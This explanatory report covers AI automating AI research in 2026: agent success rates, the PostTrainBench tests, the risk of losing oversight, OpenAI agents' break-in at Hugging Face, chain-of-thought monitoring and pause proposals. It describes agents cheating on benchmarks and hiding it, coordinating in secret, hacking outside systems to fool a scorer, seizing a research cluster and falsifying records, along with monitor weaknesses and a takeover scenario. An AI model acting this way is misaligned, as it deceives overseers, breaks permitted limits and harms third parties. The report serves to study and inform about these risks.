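Outsiders can do little to check these figures. METR had unusually good access to Anthropic when it studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even full publication might not have settled what it showed.

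### How often people have to step in

An agent can run for many hours and still save little time if it needs constant correction. OpenAI therefore used an AI classifier to review its researchers' requests, estimate how long each task would have taken a person, and determine whether the agent succeeded. It left out tasks whose outcome was unclear.

Success rates generally rose between January and July 2026, but agents still needed a lot of steering, especially on longer tasks. Over the last six months of data, a person had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

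In November OpenAI published figures that count only tasks the agents completed without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the results for two lengths of task:

| Estimated time for a person | Completed unaided, March 2026 | Completed unaided, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

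Doubling the success rate of AI agents can more than double the time they save, because someone has to check every result. Suppose a researcher gives agents 100 tasks that would each take the researcher three hours, or 300 hours in all. Checking each result takes 20 minutes, and the researcher has to redo the failures from scratch. At a success rate of 23 per cent, the checking and redoing take about 264 hours, so the agents save 12 per cent of the researcher's time. At 46 per cent they take about 195 hours, a saving of 35 per cent. The real saving is probably larger, because a failed attempt is often partly useful and a short correction may fix it.

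These success rates describe the tasks researchers chose to hand over, and those choices change over time. As researchers learn what agents are good at, they may avoid requests that are likely to fail, which would raise the rate even if the agents didn't improve. They may also hand over harder problems, which would hide some of the agents' improvement. OpenAI reports that researchers now delegate higher-level and longer tasks more often, so the shift toward harder problems is happening.

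Success rates also differed widely between kinds of work. Agents succeeded on an estimated 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but on only 25 per cent of those that involved writing inference and serving code, which runs a finished model for its users. A likely reason is that a failing training run shows recognisable symptoms that the agent mostly has to notice and report, while serving code has to be correct and extremely fast on specialised chips while many people use it at once. A lab could therefore leave an agent to watch its training runs overnight and still need experienced engineers to write its serving code.

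OpenAI announced that it had built an automated research intern. Its definition covers some tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, but sets no success rate. A month after the announcement, agents completed about a third of the four-to-eight-hour tasks unaided, and tasks of several days are presumably harder. OpenAI may still have met its goal, since human interns get help too. But a company that gave such a system a week's worth of assignments could not expect it to finish most of them.

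### PostTrainBench: a test outsiders can run

Companies choose which figures to publish, and those figures come from private data. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) is a public test of one stage of model development, post-training, which covers everything developers do to a base model after pretraining to turn it into a useful assistant.

The test gives an agent a small base model, one benchmark on which to raise the model's score, a single high-end chip, internet access and ten hours. The agent gets no starter code or training data, so it has to find or write the data, choose and run a training method, and hand in the trained model. It may not train on the benchmark's test questions or submit a different model. Rank and colleagues tested each agent on all 28 combinations of four base models and seven benchmarks, which cover mathematics, science, coding, creative writing,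 health advice and the use of software tools.

In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to improve a base model from Google's Gemma family at writing short programs. It found a set of about 203,000 training examples and started training, but hit a time limit after almost six hours, with 38 per cent of the training done. The agent cut the data to 20,000 examples and trained again. When the new model would not load, the agent worked out that a configuration file was missing and downloaded it. With 48 minutes left, it started a last, slightly larger round of training. The model's score rose from zero to 37.3 per cent in nine hours and twenty minutes, and the use of Claude cost $4.62.

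The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 23.2 per cent across all the combinations, compared with 7.5 per cent for the base models before training. The versions that the models' own developers had post-trained scored 51.1 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.5, about half a year older than Opus 4.6, scored 9.9 per cent.

Much of the gain was easy to get. Base models often fail these tests because they give their answers, even correct ones, in the wrong format. When Rank and colleagues showed the base models a few worked examples first, the average score rose to 18.1 per cent without any training. So ten hours of work by the best agent beat a handful of examples by only about five points. Rank and colleagues expected agents to reach about 30 per cent fairly easily, mostly by teaching models to follow instructions, but to find it much harder to get from there to 50 per cent.

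Agents did beat the developers on some narrow targets. In the most striking case, GPT-5.1 Codex Max, an OpenAI model, trained one of Google's Gemma models to write correct requests to software tools. The resulting model scored 89 per cent on that benchmark, compared with 67 per cent for Google's official version. Google had used far more computing power, but to build a general assistant. The agent trained its model only for this one skill, so that model would probably be much worse at everything else.

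That result also needs care because GPT-5.1 Codex Max often broke the rules on the same benchmark. The test questions were available online in a file labelled as training data, and the agent trained three of the four base models on them. An AI judge checked each run for cheating, and Rank and colleagues replaced the score of any flagged run with the untrained model's score. The 89 per cent therefore came from a run that passed the check, though they acknowledge the judge can make mistakes.

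Other agents cheated more deliberately. Claude Opus 4.6, the best performer, was also flagged most often, 12 times in 84 runs. In one case it copied test problems into its training data and renamed the functions, which made the copying harder to spot. Kimi K2.5 repeatedly failed to train its base model, then submitted the developer's finished version. GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted early in one run that it was not allowed to generate training data through OpenAI's paid service. About four and a half hours and several failed attempts later, it did so anyway, probably because the instruction was no longer in the text it could access.

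The agents could use any training method, but all of them relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Only the Claude agents tried reinforcement learning, and only as a second stage. The agents spent most of their effort improving the data and settings for supervised fine-tuning. This was competent engineering, but it is little evidence that they could have invented a new method.

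Scores have risen since then. *TrainExplorer*, a paper from November 2026, reports results for one of the base models, Qwen3-4B. The version trained by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 36.5 per cent, compared with 4.5 for the untrained model and 44.8 for the official version, so the agent closed about four fifths of the gap. This result is not directly comparable with the earlier 23.2 per cent, which averages four base models, but it exceeds the 30 per cent that Rank and colleagues expected to be easy. As in the original tests, tool use was a strength and creative writing a weakness. The agent's version beat the official one at using tools, 93.5 to 84, but scored 13.6 against 49.2 in creative writing, perhaps because good writing is harder to check than a correct request to a tool.

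Other groups have improved results by giving agents more structure, such as separate steps for planning, preparing data and keeping records. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) generates large numbers of post-training tasks and trains a model on records of agents attempting them, so that it gets better at post-training other models.

### What people still do

People still choose what to work on, as they did even in the Anthropic project where agents designed every experiment. They also judge results, including whether a surprising score is a discovery or a mistake, and decide when to give up on an approach and which methods are worth trying in a much larger training run.

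Reviewing code takes up a growing part of the time that remains. Claude produces so much code that human review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic, as Amdahl's law predicts. Similarly, employees now start far more projects and tools than the company can pursue.

Anthropic thinks Claude could let each researcher direct much more work than before, even if it never learned to choose problems well. Ideas as important as the transformer arrive years apart. In between, researchers make a system larger, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and Claude is now good at most of that. Anthropic takes seriously the objection that choosing problems is the part of research that matters most, so that automating everything else would leave AI as a very good assistant, but thinks this gives too much credit to inspiration.

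That is a good answer to the claim that automating routine work achieves little, but it is less convincing about judgement. Routine work contains many small decisions, and Claude's suggestions were usually worse than the researcher's when the researcher was on the right track. A poor decision about which experiment to scale up could also waste weeks on tens of thousands of chips, however quickly an agent wrote the code.

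The people who make these decisions are further from the details than they used to be. One Anthropic employee said they hadn't written any code themselves in about five months. Another said that on some days everything works and nothing they do seems to matter, while on others everything breaks, they don't understand why, and they realise they have lost track of what they have been doing.

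## July to October 2026: the Hugging Face break-in and the fear of losing oversight

A company can lose track of how its models are built even if AI progress never speeds up, and Chan and colleagues treat this loss of oversight as a separate risk from AI advancing faster than society can adapt. It could happen in four steps:

1. AI produces more code, data and experiments than people can review.
2. People do less of the work themselves, so they have fewer occasions to notice faults and gradually lose the skill to recognise them.
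3. The company uses AI to check what AI has produced.
4. A fault in one model's aims gets into the training data, code or evaluations of its successor, and nobody notices.

This can happen even if AI is no better at research than people, as long as it is cheap, productive and usually right.

### When people cannot read everything

A company could come to depend on AI reviewers without deciding to give up oversight. In a hypothetical company, ten engineers can each carefully review 20 code changes a day, or 200 in all. In January the company's agents propose 160 changes a day, and the engineers read every one. By June the agents propose 400 a day, so the backlog grows by 200 a day and reaches 4,000 after 20 working days. Even if the agents then stopped, the engineers would need another 20 working days to clear it.

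The company could hire ten more reviewers, tell the existing ones to spend half as long on each change, or let an AI reviewer approve the changes that look safe. The AI reviewer is the cheapest option and may be good at the job. But if the agents' output doubles again, to 800 changes a day, people will be able to read only a quarter of them, and the AI reviewer will choose which ones they read.

An AI reviewer also adds less protection if it resembles the AI that wrote the code. If each misses one fault in ten and their mistakes are unrelated, one fault in a hundred gets past both, but if they miss the same faults, one in ten does. Chan and colleagues say that using AI reliably for oversight remains an unsolved problem and that recent models have become harder to oversee.

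The loss of skill is harder to measure. Someone who repairs broken training runs every week learns what a healthy run looks like. When OpenAI's researchers began bringing fewer broken experiments to their colleagues, they saved time but had fewer chances to notice that several teams had the same strange problem.

A fault could pass to a successor by accident. For example, a model might be prone to "reward hacking", which means getting a high score in a way its developers did not intend. If it writes the next model's practice problems and the automatic checks that grade the answers, those checks may accept the same shortcuts, and training would then reward the successor for taking them. A model could also deliberately tamper with its successor's training so that the successor shared its aims, which Chan and colleagues call "poisoning" the successor's development. The accidental version requires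 much less of the model because it needs no plan or wish to deceive.

### What the agents did in July

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents were taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. Each task gives an agent software with a known weakness, which the agent must use to retrieve hidden text as proof that it succeeded. OpenAI wanted to measure its models' full abilities, so it ran the test without some of the safeguards in its public products. The agents were supposed to work alone, without internet access.

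Many of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. The agents rarely gave up on these, and some tried increasingly risky ways to pass. They found that they could use a shared internal service to leave each other messages and to reach the internet. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed in these messages.

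Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents had done. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched had used the main message board. These agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. Nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

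In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) says the agents had already found a way to work out the hidden text for any task within four hours, so they did not need to steal the answers. But they had read about ExploitGym online and believed that an automatic scorer would also check how they had got the text. Most of them seem to have attacked Hugging Face to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the agents could have submitted their answers days earlier and passed.

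The agents also worked for each other. One acted as coordinator and sent about a tenth of all the work assignments while it was active. Others ran experiments that could ruin their own chance of passing, because the results might help the group. Many recognised that they were doing something they should not. One agent paused because attacking Hugging Face was outside its task, but another posted the word "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as permission. A few refused to take part, but of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent soon joined in.

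Hugging Face had cut off the agents' access by 13 July. From then until 19 July, agents worked their way into OpenAI's own network and eventually gained full administrator control of a research computing cluster. OpenAI discovered this because of a security alert on 19 July, and the next day it connected the activity to the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI says the agents obtained a limited amount of Hugging Face's private data and did not affect any OpenAI customers' data.

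People at OpenAI had seen signs of trouble weeks before. In late May one team noticed cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using an improvised message board. In early July the agents' activity overloaded the shared service, but the leaders who handled the outage did not know how significant the messages were. Engineers rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the messages, and OpenAI restarted its tests. By 8 July the agents had a new message board.

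### What this suggests about AI-run research

None of these agents was doing AI research. The incident is still relevant to it, partly because in July agents took control, without permission, of part of the systems a company uses to build and test models. A company that automates its research gives large numbers of persistent agents access to such systems. Agents that control a research cluster may be able to alter the records people use to judge them.

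Some agents had already started to falsify records. In about 7 per cent of the roughly 1,300 transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined, an agent had made it look as if it had run one command when it had run another. All the cases they found were small, obvious trials, but they could not rule out subtler ones.

Training had also made the agents' behaviour worse before anyone recognised the pattern. OpenAI later reviewed a training run that contributed to the main model. As the run went on, agents searched more often for hidden files and for the code that graded them, and the training reinforced this. Unauthorised messages between agents also became more common, probably because OpenAI had trained agents to cooperate on other tasks. This shows that a fault can grow during training without the developers noticing, although it is not a case of one AI corrupting another, because people designed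 the training. Wijk and colleagues were not asked whether the research model would have influenced OpenAI's products indirectly, for example by writing training data for other models.

OpenAI had another example that same month of tests missing a fault. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks that a limited group of employees had been using. The model misbehaved in ways that existing tests had not covered, so OpenAI paused access and wrote new tests.

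The investigation may best illustrate the problem. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens. Even at one million each, a person reading at an ordinary speed would need about 50 hours for one transcript and more than 30 working years for all of them. The investigators had six days, so they used copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, for most of the reading. OpenAI provided the computing power, worth about $400,000, for free.

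The AI analysts made mistakes that the investigators did not catch for some time. One overlooked a large amount of data, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent description. One analyst's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analyst thought this summary might have made it sound too serious, because other agents on the message board had approved the change. Wijk and colleagues never caught an analyst lying, but were not confident that they would have noticed a lie.

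Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, goes further in a personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026). Cotra thinks that within about six months, frontier agents will probably be able to keep a group of copies running secretly inside an AI company. The group could recruit newer, more capable models, try to make them share its aims, and weaken the company's monitoring. As the company handed over more of its work, the group could come to control the development of future models. Cotra thinks the incident was more than halfway from the reward hacking of early 2026 to a full AI takeover.

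That fraction is a personal judgement, since nobody has a way to measure the distance to a takeover. The agents in July took none of the later steps. Cotra acknowledges that they were not trying hard to be sneaky or to plan far ahead, and Wijk and colleagues found that they rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. They falsified records to fool software, and according to OpenAI that software was not checking those records.

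The conditions were also unusually bad. OpenAI had given the agents a hacking test, removed some of their safeguards and set them tasks that had no honest solution. When OpenAI later ran ExploitGym with the instructions and software of its public ChatGPT product, the model's tendency to attack the surrounding systems fell more than a hundredfold. Agents that do ordinary research under normal safeguards might therefore behave much better. But a few of the agents in the test had started sending each other unauthorised messages earlier, during training.

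Some readers saw the incident mainly as a security failure. One commenter on Cotra's essay asked why OpenAI had not used computers with no internet connection, which would probably have prevented the attack. But Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers do not expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Research agents are also harder to isolate than agents taking a test, because they need shared code, data and computing clusters.

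Outsiders can check only part of what happened. OpenAI limited the investigation to seven questions and to events before 14 July, and it could remove any non-public information from the report. The investigators could not run the main model. They did not examine how the behaviour arose in training or the later takeover of OpenAI's cluster, so OpenAI's account is the main evidence for both. Critics in the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* said that an investigation on these terms was not independent. Wijk and colleagues stand by their conclusions, but they say that wanting companies to stay willing to invite outsiders affected some of their drafting decisions.

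### Reading a model's reasoning

Much of what people know about the incident comes from the agents' "chain of thought", the reasoning a model writes out before it acts or answers. OpenAI relies heavily on AI monitors that read this text for signs of misbehaviour. This monitoring works best if developers train the model on its results but not on its reasoning. If they punished the model for writing down a plan to cheat, it might learn to cheat without writing down the plan.

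These monitors were not running on the July tests. OpenAI later ran its newer monitoring system on the records and concluded that it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The agents had described their plans openly. Wijk and colleagues are not sure why the agents assumed the scorer would ignore their reasoning, when a scorer with access to the full transcript could have read it.

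Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, does not expect this method to stay as dependable. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, gives three reasons:

- Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, messages to other AIs and the use of tools. Developers have to supervise many of those exchanges, so it is harder to leave the reasoning untouched by training.
- Models are getting better at thinking about their own reasoning and manipulating it.
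- Better pretraining has made models much more capable even when they write no reasoning at all, so a monitor that reads their text may see less of what matters.

Pachocki hopes to slow the decline by learning more about what keeps reasoning readable and by training monitors that directly track the network's internal activity. He expects AI progress to be limited more and more by how much confidence people have in monitoring. His warning deserves some weight because OpenAI has relied on this method more than on any other way of checking its models, so he has little reason to understate its value.

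Even readable reasoning might not be enough. In the LessWrong discussion, one commenter pointed out that a single employee may have to handle alerts from hundreds or thousands of agents. This is the same problem as the backlog of code changes awaiting review. The employee would see summaries written by other models, and coordination between the agents might not show up in any single transcript.

In October METR reported several weaknesses that agents could have used to avoid OpenAI's internal monitoring, according to Reuters' *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* (2026). OpenAI said it had fixed those that affected its production safeguards, which METR had not checked. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes several layers of AI review followed by a human response.

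### The pause, and where the computing power went

After the incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company used the time to secure its research systems and extend its monitoring. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August.

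OpenAI also made monitoring compulsory whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. When there is an alert of the most serious kind, staff have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. The monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the agents being monitored, so a company that runs agents on 10,000 chips would need about 2,000 more to monitor them. A competitor that didn't monitor its agents could use those chips for research.

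On 7 August OpenAI restricted Astra further because of early evidence about its hacking abilities. In the following week, Astra-class models used 59.2 per cent less computing power for reinforcement learning, but other models used 17.2 per cent more, which offset about 85 per cent of the fall.

If Astra models had been using 100 units of computing power, they lost about 59 and other models gained about 50. That gain was 17.2 per cent, so the other models had been using roughly 290 units. Total use therefore fell from about 390 units to about 380, a drop of only 2 per cent. OpenAI says this fits with researchers finding other uses for chips they could no longer use for Astra.

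The figures cover one week at one company, and they describe the August restrictions, not the two-week pause before them. Moving the work to weaker models may have made it safer, which was the purpose of the restrictions. But the result is a problem for anyone who wants to slow AI development by restricting only the most capable model. Researchers can use the same chips to test ideas on other models, then apply what they learn once the restrictions end.

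### Could automated researchers solve the problem?

OpenAI's main reply to the fear of losing oversight is that an automated AI researcher could also be an automated alignment researcher. If AI makes research cheaper, companies can do far more work on making models safe. Pachocki, who also wants AI companies to slow down voluntarily, argues that they should direct their automated research at new alignment and monitoring methods and use the results to justify each further increase in capability.

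This has some support. Pachocki points out that progress in alignment has usually been linked to general progress in AI. Learning from people's preferences was essential to the first AI assistants, and developers could monitor written reasoning only once they had models that reasoned in writing. He also says there is no satisfactory theory of how a model will apply what it has learned to new situations, and that people are unlikely to find one soon without more powerful AI. Claude agents had already beaten two human researchers on a problem about supervising stronger models. Investigators could not have examined the July attack in the time available without AI analysts, although the analysts made mistakes.

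But somebody has to check the alignment research too. A computer could score the Claude agents' answers, but many alignment questions can't be scored this way, such as whether a model will behave well when it believes nobody is watching. Pachocki himself says that current training methods improve easily measured abilities faster than others. If so, AI may become good at raising benchmark scores well before it becomes good at the hardest parts of alignment. OpenAI also says it cannot assume that safety work will keep up.

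People can check some kinds of alignment work much more easily than others. If an AI doing research reports a flaw in a model, a person can often confirm the flaw by reproducing it. If the AI reports no serious flaws, the person has to trust its search, and the AI might have the same flaws as the model. Automated research therefore seems more likely to help companies find flaws than to help them determine when it is safe to stop looking.

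## May to December 2026: what researchers warned of in public and asked for

Some researchers at AI companies had begun to warn about automated research before the July break-in. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated in *Automating AI Research*, an issue of the newsletter Import AI, that there was at least a 60 per cent chance that an AI system could build its own successor with no people involved by the end of 2028. He came to this view reluctantly and was not sure society was ready for it.

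### A forecast for 2028

Clark did not expect this to happen in 2026 and put the chance for 2027 at 30 per cent. If both numbers are right and it has not happened by the end of 2027, the chance that it happens in 2028 is 30/70, or about 43 per cent. Clark thought a smaller model might train its successor sooner, because frontier models cost far more and depend on the hard work of many people.

The evidence was public and came mostly from benchmarks. The best score on SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix real bugs, rose from about 2 per cent in late 2023 to 93.9 per cent. On MLE-Bench, a set of 75 machine-learning competitions, the best score rose from 16.9 to 64.4 per cent in sixteen months. METR estimates the length of task that a model can complete about half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. According to Clark, that length grew from 30 seconds in 2022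 to about 12 hours in 2026.

Clark knew that every benchmark has flaws but relied on the fact that they all pointed the same way. But most of them share the flaw of rewarding work that a computer can score, which makes them better evidence about engineering than about deciding what to study. Clark largely accepted this, arguing that AI can already automate most and perhaps all of AI engineering, but that as of May it had not shown the creativity some research needs. That is why the estimate for 2027 is so much lower. If no frontier model has trained its successor by the end of 2028, Clark will conclude that today's methods have a fundamental deficiency that people must fix.

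One of the dangers Clark listed was that small errors in alignment would compound. If a method is 99.9 per cent accurate and loses the same fraction with each generation of models, its accuracy falls to about 95 per cent after 50 generations and 61 per cent after 500. At three months a generation, though, 500 generations would take 125 years. The decline becomes alarming if generations are very short or the method starts out less accurate. A method that starts at 99 per cent falls to 61 per cent after only 50 generations. These figures hold only if nobody repairs the errors along the way, and people could repair them only if they still understood the systems.

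### Anthropic's conditional offer to pause

Clark's newsletter contained no specific request. In June, Clark and a colleague, Marina Favaro, wrote *When AI builds itself* for Anthropic. It describes three possible futures and what the company would do about them.

In the first future, progress stalls. More data and computing power might not produce the judgement of a great researcher, or the world might run short of chips or electricity. Anthropic thinks this unlikely, since none of the abilities it measures has stopped improving. Even if progress did stall, it would expect large changes. In the first weeks of a security project called Glasswing, Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious flaws in important software, far faster than people could fix them.

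Anthropic thinks we are probably heading for the second future, in which AI does most of the development work while people choose the direction and judge the results. A company of 100 people could then do the work of 10,000 or more, and a government could use the same productivity to watch its whole population.

Full recursive self-improvement comes in the third. The pace of progress would depend on computing power and on how quickly AI found ways to use it better, while people mostly checked the work of a "virtual lab". Anthropic is least certain about what would happen to alignment. The models might solve problems that people have not, or be wise enough to stop if they couldn't. Or the rare faults of today's models might grow with each generation until people lost control. Anthropic adds that people might be unable to build tools to tell which was happening.

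The company therefore wants the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development. It expects it would pause too if other developers at or near the frontier did so and everyone could verify it. Several well-funded companies in more than one country would have to stop under the same conditions and agree on what starts the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. Anthropic compares this to arms control but expects it to be harder, because a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo and uses equipment with many other purposes.

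This is an expectation, not a promise, and a single holdout near the frontier would release Anthropic from it. Neither it nor the company's safety policy commits Anthropic to pausing in a close race with a careless competitor. Anthropic argues that pausing alone would achieve much less, since it would mainly change who was in front. That seems right over a few years, but over a few months a pause by the leading company would still delay progress at the frontier until a rival caught up.

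### Pacing the Frontier

On 28 July, about a week after OpenAI linked its own agents to the attack on Hugging Face, more than a thousand employees of AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. They could not predict how much this would speed up progress, but they saw a real risk that AI would advance faster than people could understand or control it. They added that society might need more time, and that no company or country wants to slow down alone. Their only request was that the US government support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing "the frontier of automated AI development".

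The signatories wanted tools for slowing down "if it ever becomes necessary", as Fortune (2026) reported, but they did not ask anyone to slow down. ABC11's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), a CNN report, got this wrong in its headline and first sentence.

That distinction allowed people who did not object to the current pace to sign. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic, for example, did not think the pace was dangerous yet. Dawn Song, a vice-president of AI research at Meta, called deliberate pacing a potentially extreme measure that might never be needed, but signed because nobody could safely invent such a measure in the middle of a crisis.

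The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the list on the evening of 28 July and counted 1,134 signatories, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The blogger Simon Willison put the number at 1,324 by early August. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. Google DeepMind's most senior signatory in the first list was its chief strategy officer.

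*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, compares the number of signatures with staff numbers from LinkedIn. On the first evening, about 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google DeepMind's. The Google DeepMind figure is probably too high, because some of the Google signatories work in other parts of the company. The staff numbers also include recruiters and sales staff, many of whom may never have considered the question, and people had had only hours to sign. The list is good evidence that some people at the top of these companies share the worry, but it doesn't show what most of their researchers think.

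### Why each company waits for the others

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' situation to a well-known problem in game theory. Suppose two companies, A and B, each decide whether to slow down or race, and we score the outcomes by how good they are for each company:

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
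| A races | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

A does better by racing whether B slows down (4 instead of 3) or races (1 instead of 0). The same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each, although both would prefer to slow down together and get 3 each.

An agreement could change this if each company had a good chance of catching the other cheating. Let p be the probability that A discovers B's secret racing early enough to start racing again itself, which leaves both with 1. Then B's average result from cheating is:

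4 × (1 − p) + 1 × p = 4 − 3p

Keeping the agreement is worth 3, so B does better by keeping it whenever p is above one third. But suppose automated research makes a lead so valuable that racing alone is worth 10. Cheating is then worth 10 − 9p on average, and B keeps the agreement only if p is above about 78 per cent. Verification therefore has to improve as automated research becomes more powerful, which helps explain why the signatories wanted governments to start work on the verification tools early.

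But the companies might be in a different game. If a company that races alone is likely to lose control of its own AI, that outcome might be worth only 2 to it. Each company would then prefer to slow down as long as it expected the other to do the same, and would race only out of distrust. In that case, just finding out what rivals think helps a great deal. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed partly to help make the possible need for coordination common knowledge. Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, thought coordination would become possible once people in China, the United States and the companies all knew that the others wanted to slow down too.

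Which game the companies are playing depends on how dangerous their leaders think winning would be. The problem also gets harder with more than two companies, since each has more rivals to watch. Even companies that trust each other may not be free to make a deal, because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. Several signatories mentioned this obstacle, and it is one reason they turned to the government.

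### What the signatories disagreed about

The nonprofits Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI helped organise the statement, according to The Decoder, which also notes that the signatories did not necessarily agree with each other. Their published comments differ most over how soon anyone should slow down. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, wrote that the world might soon need an internationally coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban on AI development. Danny Sawyer, a research scientist at Google, expected pacing to be extremely difficult and feared it could do more harm than good, but signed in the belief that a planned attempt would be better than a sudden one.

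They also had different worries about who might misuse the tools. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI gave a "conflicted endorsement" because he opposed regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules for their own benefit, and was wary of what governments might do with the technology. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines objected that many proposals for a pause would put control of AI in a few hands. Dylan Moore of OpenAI wanted the United States to keep its lead and not slow down while competitors went ahead. Joshua Achiam, also of OpenAI, was not sure that automated research was the right thing for the government to learn to pace.

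A few of the comments came from people who develop frontier models themselves. Nicholas Joseph, who leads pretraining at Anthropic, said that models do more of that team's work every month, including designing and analyzing experiments, and that this has significantly sped up its progress. Joseph did not know whether or where this would level off. Geoff Penington of OpenAI had once wished that big improvements in training were easier to find, but now half wished they were harder. These are impressions, not measurements, but they come from people who would notice early if the work had changed.

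Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought the signatories had softened their message too much. In comments that thezvi reprints, Soares wrote that experts disagree about whether AI's chance of destroying civilisation is 2 to 20 per cent or above 90 per cent, and that if engineers disagreed in this way about a bridge, somebody would close it. Soares wanted the signatories to say that society may need the option "to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control". thezvi also preferred that wording but thought the organisers would have lost many signatures by using the word "stop".

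One of that newsletter's readers raised a more practical problem. Employees have the most influence over their own managers, but the managers at OpenAI and Anthropic already supported this statement. It was aimed at the US government, which was reluctant to share decisions about a military technology with other countries. The reader compared the signatories to the physicists who opposed nuclear weapons, who had little effect on policy even though physicists had built the bomb.

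### From an option to an actual slowdown

Within six weeks, some lawmakers were asking for more. In a letter to the companies on 4 September (New York State Assembly, 2026), the lawmakers who led the writing of three state AI safety laws described the recent behaviour of AI agents as a warning shot. They asked the companies to pace frontier development together until work on alignment and safety had caught up. Unlike the employees, they did not ask the companies to wait for tools from Washington.

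Two days later OpenAI's chief scientist published *An Alien Mind*. Pachocki predicted that developers would find it harder to monitor their models. He also described a night in 2023 when early results convinced him he would live to see machines meaningfully smarter than people. He and a colleague spent that night at the office, wondering how to alert everyone else.

Pachocki also addressed what he considers the best argument for training much smarter models quickly, which is that companies may need powerful, aligned AI to protect infrastructure and to stop rogue agents as they act. In a passage that Willison quotes, he accepts this need but writes that it must not become "an excuse for recklessness". The argument can be used to justify better models indefinitely, because every model that is good at defence is evidence that someone could build one that is good at attack, which is a reason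 to build a better defender. Pachocki would base the pace on confidence in monitoring, which works only if companies are willing to wait when that confidence is lacking.

Anthropic's chief executive then asked for an actual slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. He thought that in 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents as badly behaved as those in July but more capable might be able to take over the entire internet. In *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, Berkowitz (2026) reported on 12 September that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI now wanted to slow down.

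Amodei thought earlier proposals for a pause had made little sense because the models of 2023 were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. Studying their alignment would have been like trying to learn human psychology from experiments on bacteria. Researchers can learn much more about what can go wrong from today's models. He believed that spending even one or two extra years on alignment could greatly reduce the danger.

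His plan has three steps, which companies and governments could take in any order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, the sort of continuous access its own employees have. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support to be legal.
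3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

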